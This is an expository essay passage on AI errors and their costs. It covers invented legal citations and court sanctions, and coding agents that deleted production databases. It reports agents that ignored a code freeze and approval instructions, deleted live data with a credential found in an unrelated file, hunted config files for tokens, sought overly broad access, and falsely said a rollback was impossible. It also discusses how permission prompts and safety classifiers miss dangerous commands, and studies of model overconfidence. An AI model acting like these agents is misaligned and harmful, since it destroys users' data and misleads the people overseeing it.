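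Most fines are small, and Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among US cases in which a lawyer had to pay. The largest US amount it found in the database was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases. Of that, $15,500 was a penalty, at $500 per fake case and $1,000 per fake quotation, and the rest covered the other side's legal fees. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) recounts that the court also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good, partly because the evidence suggested that a client had taken part. A smaller tracker, Legal AI Governance, lists a fee award of $1,578,172 in an Arkansas case, *Hatfield v. Pirani*, which would far exceed the amount in *Couvrette*.

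Suspension from practice or loss of the case can be a harsher penalty than a fine. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months (*Lnu v. Blanche*). In February 2026 a New York judge ended a case because a lawyer kept answering requests for corrections with more fake citations (Ars Technica, *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case*, 2026).

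### Why lawyers skip the check

Schwartz wrongly assumed a tool that returned citations must have found them somewhere. When he couldn't find *Varghese*, he thought it was unpublished or hard to access. Fewer lawyers can plausibly make that mistake now, so other explanations of why lawyers file invented citations matter more.

The person who signs a document often didn't write it, so each person involved can assume that someone else has checked it. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah case in Charlotin's database, an unlicensed clerk used ChatGPT and neither of the firm's lawyers reviewed the petition before filing it. In *Lnu*, law graduates without licences wrote the arguments and the lawyers didn't vet the citations.

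Some lawyers check a model's work with another model. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* describes a California lawyer who had ChatGPT "enhance" his drafts and then ran them through other AI platforms to find errors. In his opening brief, 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated.

Better tools may also make people less careful, since a lawyer who has checked 200 citations and found them all real has little reason to check the next. Even if a tool invented only 1% of its citations, independently of one another, a brief with 20 citations would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one fake ($1 - 0.99^{20}$).

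Lack of time and money probably contributes too. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, found that 90% of the law firms in the cases recorded by October 2025 were solo practices or small firms. Such firms are common, though, and without knowing their share of all filings it is hard to say how much riskier they are. Lacking a subscription to a legal database is also a weak excuse for citing a fake case, because the non-profit Free Law Project offers a free citation look-up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a version for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations.

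Under the threshold rule, a model that often invents cases can still be useful to someone who runs this check, because the check takes very little time and catches nearly every invented case. Catching an invented quotation attributed to a real case, or a real case that doesn't support the argument, requires reading the case. That takes much longer and can use up the time the model saved.

### Tools built for lawyers

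Legal publishers responded to hallucination by having the model search a database of real law and write its answer from the documents it retrieved. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested products of this kind from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support its claims. The tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes these figures, but they come from tests run in 2024 and are poor estimates for today's products.

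More recent evidence comes mainly from court cases, which can show that an error still happens but not how often. In January 2026 a Pennsylvania judge fined a lawyer $4,000 for eight fake citations from what the court called one of the "most premier" research tools, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). In *United States v. Farris*, decided that April, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product, to draft two briefs. Every case he cited was real, but the briefs contained three invented quotations and misstated what two of the cases had decided.

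The errors in *Farris* may be more typical of newer systems. Hicks cites a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A citation look-up would catch none of these errors. A citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision, can catch reliance on overturned decisions, but noticing a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the case.

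### How courts responded

Courts have mostly applied rules they already had. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a document to the court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their position. Lawyers also have a professional duty of candour, which forbids them to knowingly make false statements to a court and requires them to correct any they have made. In 2024 the American Bar Association confirmed in Formal Opinion 512 that these duties cover work done with generative AI.

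Some judges have added disclosure orders. In Georgia, Judge Marc Treadwell requires self-represented plaintiffs to disclose any AI use and attest that their submissions are accurate, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*. Disclosure helps the judge and the opponent see which filings to check more closely, but it also covers harmless uses such as polishing grammar, and it doesn't ensure that anyone looks up the cited cases. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for AI but decided the existing rules were enough.

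The leading English ruling is *Ayinde*, in which the High Court decided two cases together in June 2025. In one, a barrister representing a homeless man in a housing claim against a London council cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, a solicitor relied on his own client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited were fictitious. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that serious breaches could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, because guidance alone was not enough.

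Problems with AI use in court continued after *Ayinde*. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In a £16 million dispute between oil companies, a barrister built an argument on an invented ruling. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary case that apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search.

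Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained errors such as invented quotations. They later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. A judge's errors are more worrying than a lawyer's, because an opponent has good reason to check a brief before the judge relies on it, but a ruling takes effect at once and the losing side may have to appeal. Charlotin lists a California case, *H. C. v. Contreras*, under both "Lawyer" and "Judge". An appeals court reversed the judgment in May 2026.

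### Banning the tool or holding the signer responsible

A court that wanted to forbid language models in legal research altogether would first have to say which products the ban covered. In the US cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of 587 entries. About half of those named ChatGPT or another GPT model, but 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. The writing aid Grammarly also appears in the database, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). Because search engines now also provide AI-written answers, a lawyer could break a ban unintentionally.

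Holding the signer responsible for the document avoids this problem, because the court doesn't need to find out how the error arose. In *In re Nwaubani* (2026), a lawyer denied using AI, and the Fourth Circuit publicly admonished him for citing nonexistent cases without deciding whether he had used it. The rule also doesn't go out of date as models improve, and it lets lawyers use models for any task the models do well.

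Penalties work only after the event, and only if they deter people. An Alabama federal judge wrote in 2025 that reprimands and modest fines had not been enough, and the Sixth Circuit said much the same about small fines in 2026. The rising number of cases seems to support both courts, but many more lawyers now use AI, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations could have fallen.

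The case for the signer rule is strong for lawyers, who can look up a case with little effort, detect the error, and lose their licence if they don't. The best argument for restricting the tool instead is that people who represent themselves have no licence to lose and may not be able to tell whether a case supports their argument, even if they can look it up. New York legislators have considered a bill to ban generative AI from giving legal advice and let people sue chatbot owners who break the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Developers can also restrict legal advice through their own terms.

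### People without a lawyer

Such a ban would take a useful tool away from people who have few other options. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes a Google engineering manager named Zhong who, with his son, used AI to draft and file complaints. Zhong speaks English as a second language, has no legal training, and calls AI "a game changer".

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a working paper by Shah and Levy covering 4.5 million federal civil lawsuits, is the best-known evidence on whether people without lawyers benefit from AI. For two decades they brought about 11% of these cases. In fiscal year 2025 their share reached 16.8%, and they filed 41,490 cases, nearly double the average before AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. Shah and Levy also ran a detector for AI-written text on 1,600 complaints. It flagged essentially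 none from before the AI period and more than 18% of those from 2026, according to the abstract quoted in Reason's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI*.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the paper can't prove that AI caused the increase. The objection is fair, since the increase and the spread of chatbots only coincide. The detector results suggest that AI probably contributed, because false alarms would have appeared in the older complaints too. But the results don't show how many of these people would have sued anyway.

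Self-represented litigants have not become more likely to win, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Critics take this as evidence that AI isn't helping. But if the success rate held steady while the number of cases nearly doubled, the number of people winning would have nearly doubled too, and some of them might never have sued without AI. If the rate fell, the gain would be smaller or zero.

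Defendants have to answer weak claims, and courts have more to process. In 2025, docket entries from the first 180 days of self-represented cases were 158% above the pre-AI average. The litigants also risk penalties. Bloomberg Government counted at least 24 in the US whom courts had fined over their use of AI since mid-2023, and a Maine court in 2023 dismissed a self-represented plaintiff's complaint and made the plaintiff pay the other side's legal fees.

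## Coding agents with access to live systems

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, so a lawyer has time to look up a case before filing. A coding agent is a model that edits program files and runs commands on a computer. Its commands take effect as soon as they run, so nobody can check them first unless somebody builds in a pause, and some are irreversible. Mistakes in the code itself are usually easy to undo because programmers keep old versions. Data is harder to replace, because a company's live database, called the production database, changes with every order and sign-up, and a deleted record may exist nowhere else.

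### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language instructions. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was enthusiastic at first and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), didn't mind running up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. Then the agent deleted the app's production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles by SaaStr's count.

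Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent could still write to the database, and Replit had no setting to prevent this. Lemkin hadn't realised that the app used the same database for testing and live data. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands.

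Afterwards the agent wrote an apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part" and attributed its actions to panic (Fortune, 2025). Its account is weak evidence about the cause, since a model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version. He tried one anyway and it worked. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr calls the false claim a lie, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so it seems more likely that the agent guessed wrong. If Lemkin had believed the claim, he could have permanently lost data that was recoverable.

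On 20 July he tried another freeze. He posted that there was no way to enforce one, and the agent broke it seconds later.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". Within 72 hours he had announced automatic separation of test and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent could only plan. Replit also gave the agent the company's internal documentation. Apart from the documentation, these fixes did not depend on the model behaving better.

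### Two deletions in 2026

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane). The agent, the coding tool Cursor, was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into mismatched login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the live data.

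The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories and emails. Railway eventually recovered the database, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Cursor, in its standing instructions, and PocketOS, in its project rules, both told the agent to avoid destructive actions that nobody had requested. The agent later quoted one of these rules in its explanation and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane concludes that such instructions "are advisory, not enforcing", and the Replit freeze supports this.

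A newer model made a similar mistake three months later. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands. The agent used Prisma, a database tool, to compare two versions of a database's structure. For this, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database, which the tool wipes at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, according to Prisma. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database. Within minutes, all 22 tables were gone, along with the site's users and reviews.

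This time the agent stopped, reported the damage at once and said it was at fault. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database. The prompt, accurate report was a clear improvement on Replit's agent, because people recover faster when they know what happened. But in both 2026 cases the agent ran a destructive command on a live system as if it were a test system, and using a more capable model did not prevent this.

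These incidents don't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Some reports also have little evidence behind them. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relies on a Reddit post that is no longer online.

### Separate test and live databases

Replit now gives every app separate development and production databases. According to its current documentation, the agent can change the development database but can't modify the production one, which it reads through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure, such as removing a column, reach the live data when the user publishes the app. Before that, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and waits for approval. These safeguards would have prevented the deletion of Lemkin's database, though a user can still approve a harmful change.

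Keeping separate development and production databases is inconvenient, especially early in a project when their structure changes daily. In the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user calls the separation "a little annoying" and asks how to go back. Other users suggest connecting the published app to the development database or having the agent write a script that copies test data into production, both of which remove much of the protection.

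Separation also has to cover every route to the live data. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent got from there to the live data with a token that worked everywhere.

### Narrow credentials

PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane didn't know that it could also delete databases, and he blames Railway for issuing tokens that nobody could limit. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment. He admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

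Both have a point. A token limited to staging couldn't have deleted the live volume. But PocketOS needed to change domains on its live service, and Abdelwahab describes limiting tokens by project and environment without mentioning limits on which operations they allow, so a token for the live environment might still have been able to delete the volume. Crane also asks for limits by operation, which would have prevented the deletion even with the token stored in a file.

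Narrow credentials take time to set up, and each new task may need a new one, so users who don't want to be interrupted grant too much access at the start. Agents can also choose access that is too broad. When an engineer at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Anthropic's internal incident log also includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. A token that expires quickly, or that is never stored on the developer's disk, reduces this risk. Railway sells a connection for agents that works this way, but Crane distrusted it because he believed it had the same permissions as the token used to delete his data.

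### Planning without execution

In a planning mode, the agent can read files and propose changes but can't make them. Lemkin could have used one to keep discussing the app during his freeze. Planning mode slows the user down, because no work gets done until it ends, and it gives no protection afterwards. For this reason, SaaStr doubts that Replit's version truly enforces a freeze.

The software around the model also has to block the commands, because the model may not follow an instruction to plan. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in how the planning mode enforced its limits.

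### Approval before irreversible steps

Many coding agents ask permission before running a command. In principle, this human review would stop any of the deletions above, but in practice people approve most requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that by August the rate was 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

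Users who approve most commands aren't necessarily careless, since most commands are harmless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data may refuse more often. Low stakes don't explain the decline over a session as well, and that decline is consistent with automation bias.

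Anthropic responded by having another model make most of these decisions. In "auto mode", a classifier examines each potentially risky command and blocks it if it looks destructive or goes beyond what the user authorised. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decisions. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user decides again. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026.

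The classifier blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment, but those commands were clearly dangerous and therefore easier to catch. In March, Anthropic had tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't clearly authorise deleting its history. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, after which the agent usually needed one more attempt.

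Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, though its experiment suggests that such a review will fail if it comes after dozens of other prompts.

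Asking users for approval less often, and about more meaningful decisions, might work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, but they show that people read the plans. A plan is also easier to judge than a command. In the Opus 5 case, an approval prompt would have shown a "migrate diff" command with the live database's address in one of its fields, and a tired user could easily have approved it.

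### Backups and undo

Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when a person used its website, but deletions through its programming interface, which the PocketOS agent used, were immediate. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for both. Such a delay uses some storage but gives people time to notice a mistaken deletion.

Backups help only if the command that deletes the data can't also delete the backups. Crane found that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the most recent copy he could reach was three months old. Abdelwahab says that Railway also kept disaster copies elsewhere, and that the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. On that Saturday, though, nobody could yet restore the data, so Crane's customers had to do without it.

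Replit keeps a continuous history of each production database, by default for seven days, and users can restore the database to any second in that period, according to Replit's recovery guide. But a restore replaces the whole database, so the app also loses legitimate orders placed after that moment. Longer histories cost more to store. No backup can recall a leaked file or an email, or reverse an injury caused by a machine that a model controls. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending private code or secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks.

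### Limiting access without predicting failure

In the threshold rule, these restrictions mostly reduce the loss from an error, $C$, rather than raise the model's success rate. Suppose a database command has a benefit of 10 if it works, a loss of 10,000 if it destroys the data, and an alternative worth nothing. The agent then has to be right 99.9% of the time ($10{,}000/10{,}010$). If an undo function reduces the loss to 50, the threshold falls to about 83% ($50/60$). A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the errors lowers it only to 99.88%, even ignoring the time the review takes. The inputs other than the 13.6% are invented, but a reliable undo function will usually lower the threshold more than an inattentive reviewer will.

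A deployer can also limit what an agent can access without knowing which tasks it will fail. Denying the agents any means of changing live data would have prevented both database deletions in 2026. A list of forbidden tasks probably would not have, because neither agent's task looks like one to keep from a good coding model. The PocketOS agent was doing routine work in a test environment, and the Opus 5 agent was helping to rework a website's comparison pages. The limit on access wouldn't need revising every time a new model came out.

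The deployer does need to know what is valuable and every route the agent could take to reach it, which Crane didn't. That is still easier to find out than where a model will fail, because it concerns the deployer's own systems. The larger objection is that limits on access block good actions along with bad ones. An agent that can't write to a production database can't repair it if it fails overnight. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, so companies have a strong incentive to give agents more freedom.

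This approach works only where the harm depends on access that someone can withhold. A chatbot that tells a patient to wait until morning can cause harm without access to any system, because the patient carries out the advice.

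## Experiments on whether models can predict their own failures

Where limits on access can't prevent the harm, a model would have to detect and report when it is likely to be wrong. Its own estimate of its chance of success is also the easiest value of $p$ to obtain for the threshold rule. Researchers test how accurate these estimates are by asking a model how likely it is to succeed and comparing its answers with the results.

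### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so it should succeed on about 80% of the tasks where it predicts an 80% chance of success. If it predicts 80% on every task but succeeds on half of them, it is badly calibrated. Its overconfidence, the predicted success rate minus the actual one, is 30 percentage points.

This model also has no discrimination, meaning that its confidence doesn't separate tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen success higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and a model that gives every task 80% confidence scores 0.5, the same as guessing, because every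 pair ties.

A model can have good discrimination and bad calibration, or the reverse. Suppose a model solves half its tasks. If it assigned a 90% chance of success to every task it went on to solve and 80% to every task it failed, its AUROC would be 1, but it would be overconfident by 35 points on average. If it assigned 50% to every task, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

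Bad calibration is easier to repair than an inability to separate likely successes from likely failures. If a model's estimates are 90% when it succeeds and 80% when it fails, a deployer who keeps records will soon notice and can act on the difference. Records don't help if the model's estimate is always 50%. For high-stakes uses, though, even good calibration is hard to confirm. The invented drug dose in the opening section had a threshold of 0.9995. A tester would need about 6,000 answers rated at that level, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that such answers fail no more than once in 2,000.

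### Confidence before and after an attempt

A model can forecast whether it will fail at a task, or review its work afterwards and estimate whether it has failed. Only a forecast helps if the attempt itself can do damage, as when an agent runs a command on a live database. A review can help someone decide whether to use the work.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked a model whether its own proposed answer was true and measured the probability it gave to the word "True". According to *Not One Belief* (2026), these probabilities were fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks with a single question and answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained several models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

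This was encouraging early evidence of self-knowledge, but answering one question is much simpler than the work agents now do. Customers of closed models generally can't see the models' internal probabilities, so most later studies ask the model to state a percentage, which may be less accurate.

### Forecasts on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on how well models forecast their own success. In the first, they showed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked how likely they were to solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately from making the forecasts. The researchers switched reasoning off in models that can reason at length before answering, because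 those models could have solved a task in their hidden reasoning before giving a forecast.

Every model was overconfident despite the warning. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts separated successes from failures better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models were generally no better than weaker ones on either measure. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

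Claude's falling overconfidence may partly reflect better coding rather than better self-knowledge. A model that always predicts 90% is overconfident by 50 points if it solves 40% of tasks, but by 30 points if it solves 60%. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. The rise in AUROC is therefore better evidence that Claude models improved at predicting their own failures, though that rise is less certain than the fall in overconfidence.

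Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, found a similarly moderate ability on exam questions. They gave each model four questions at a time, with the answers, and asked it to rank the questions by how difficult it would find them. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained to reason did no better than their counterparts without that training.

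### The work contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act sensibly on their forecasts. They offered each model nine single-task coding contracts in a row. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. The model learned the result of each contract it accepted before it saw the next offer, so it could adjust.

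The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every contract, would therefore earn nothing on average. A model that could perfectly predict which tasks it could solve would accept only those and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. In the threshold rule, the benefit and the cost are both 1 and the alternative is worth 0, so a model should accept whenever its chance of success is above 50%.

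GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained overconfident too, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, which means it got no better at distinguishing the tasks it would complete from those it would fail.

An invented example shows why that is enough to make money. Suppose a model accepts the half of the contracts it rates highest and solves 70% of them. It earns an average of 40 cents per accepted contract (70 minus 30), or 20 cents per contract offered. If it accepted every contract, it would earn nothing, although its forecasts would be just as informative.

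The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet. All of the models still predicted success more than half the time on average, even after failing about half of the tasks they had attempted. Real contracts would probably be harder to judge, because the researchers used only tasks that all of the tested models had solved or all had failed, which left out the borderline cases.

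### Sensible choices based on bad estimates

Lost profit could come from bad estimates or bad decisions. To separate the two, Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model had a confidence cut-off above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them. They checked each level of winnings separately, since a model might take more risks when it is ahead. Nearly all decisions fitted such a cut-off.

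The cut-offs also imply how much each model's choices favour gains over losses. Let $u(w)$ be the value of having won $w$ dollars so far, and $p_T$ the cut-off at that point. A model exactly at its cut-off gains nothing by choosing either way, so

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

Setting $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$ fixes the scale. A cut-off of 0.5 then gives $u(-1) = -1$, so a loss counts as much as a gain. A cut-off of 0.7 gives $u(-1) = -0.7/0.3$, or about $-2.3$, so a loss counts more than twice as much. Barkan and colleagues found that every model always valued more money over less and was cautious about losses. The models' decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they stated, but they earned less than they could have because those estimates were too high.

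Telling a model to be careful may not solve the problem. The prompt had already told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, but a model can follow that instruction and still accept a task it can't do, because it estimates its chance of success at 85%.

The stated numbers may not have guided the choices. Each model had to write its estimate and then its decision on the same line, which would encourage it to make the two agree. Barkan and colleagues interpret the agreement as support for the view that models report their confidence reliably, but the support would be stronger if the estimate and the decision came from separate conversations.

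### Confidence during long tasks

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix reported problems in existing software. The agent could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, on each task. After each action, it estimated its chance of eventual success. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the agent learned more about the task.

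Most of the ten models did not get better at predicting their own success as they worked through a task. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and in the later steps their AUROC fell below its starting value. For several of them, it recovered when they reflected on the finished work. Models that reasoned before acting predicted no better than those that didn't, and sometimes worse. Claude's improvement on single-step forecasts therefore did not carry over to long tasks.

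The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers have since replaced both. They have also replaced the three slightly newer models in the next study.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. A second agent, running the same model as the agent doing the work, made the estimates. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the project's files but not run anything. After the attempt, it could also read the proposed fix.

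| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Kaddour and colleagues emphasise that Gemini 3 Pro, after seeing the work, predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. Its forecasts beforehand were even worse, averaging 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task above another.

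All three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the finished work than before. With only 100 tasks, the differences are within the margin of error, but there is no sign that seeing the work helped. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. On one task, the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an exact name that it couldn't look up. The reviewing agent saw code that looked sound and gave 82%, but the fix failed. The reviewers couldn't run tests, but a coding agent that can will often have better evidence.

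Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, rather than to judge whether the fix was correct, reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell equally on good and bad fixes, so a deployer could have done as well or better by adjusting its confidence scores afterwards. For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad fixes, which means the instruction made them better at telling good fixes from bad ones, if the result holds in a larger sample.

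Asking several models would not have been much of a safeguard either. Before the attempt, all three made the same pass-or-fail prediction for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through tasks, but their results differed from those of Barkan and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, when its actual success rate was 27%. Its confidence fell at least as much on successful tasks as on failed ones. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned an onlooker reading an unfinished record. In both studies, changes in confidence during the work predicted the result poorly.

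In web research, agents' confidence predicted failure much better at the end of a task than halfway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The agents searched the internet for answers to difficult questions and stated their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the end, but halfway through, none of the measures of uncertainty the researchers tried exceeded 0.60. Agents often abandoned one line of search and started another, so low confidence halfway through could mean only that the agent was about to drop its current line. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence is low. That is reasonable when a failed attempt wastes only computing time, but it doesn't help when an early step can delete a database.

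The gap between 0.85 for web research and about 0.55 for reviewing code may arise because an agent that has found a candidate answer online can check it against each part of the question, while the code reviewers could only read the code. However, the studies also used different models. Robots and other agents that act in an environment seem to fall in between. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), all eight models assessed the outcome more accurately after the task than before it, but they still generally overestimated how much they had completed.

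### Questions that nobody can answer as asked

Sometimes the right response is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the question can't be answered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out something essential. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight, so a confident answer could hurt the dog.

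Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often models abstained when they should have. The rate was close to perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on one set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about equally often.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the extra training had improved accuracy. When the researchers let one of the reasoning models reason at greater length, it solved more problems but did not abstain more often, and on some questions it abstained less.

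Training rewards are the likely cause. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, so the models are rewarded for reaching a definite answer and have little chance to learn that some problems have none. In a series of models saved at successive stages of training, abstention worsened after the stage that used such rewards, which supports this explanation. But it remains a hypothesis, and the 24% comes from just two pairs of models. For OpenAI's o1, more reasoning effort had mixed effects.

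An instruction describing when to abstain, which deployers can easily add, helped both kinds of model without causing many unnecessary refusals. All the main models tested, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, have newer replacements, so the exact rates are out of date. The effect of rewarding definite answers is worth retesting, because it could persist in any model trained that way.

### Detecting the problem and answering anyway

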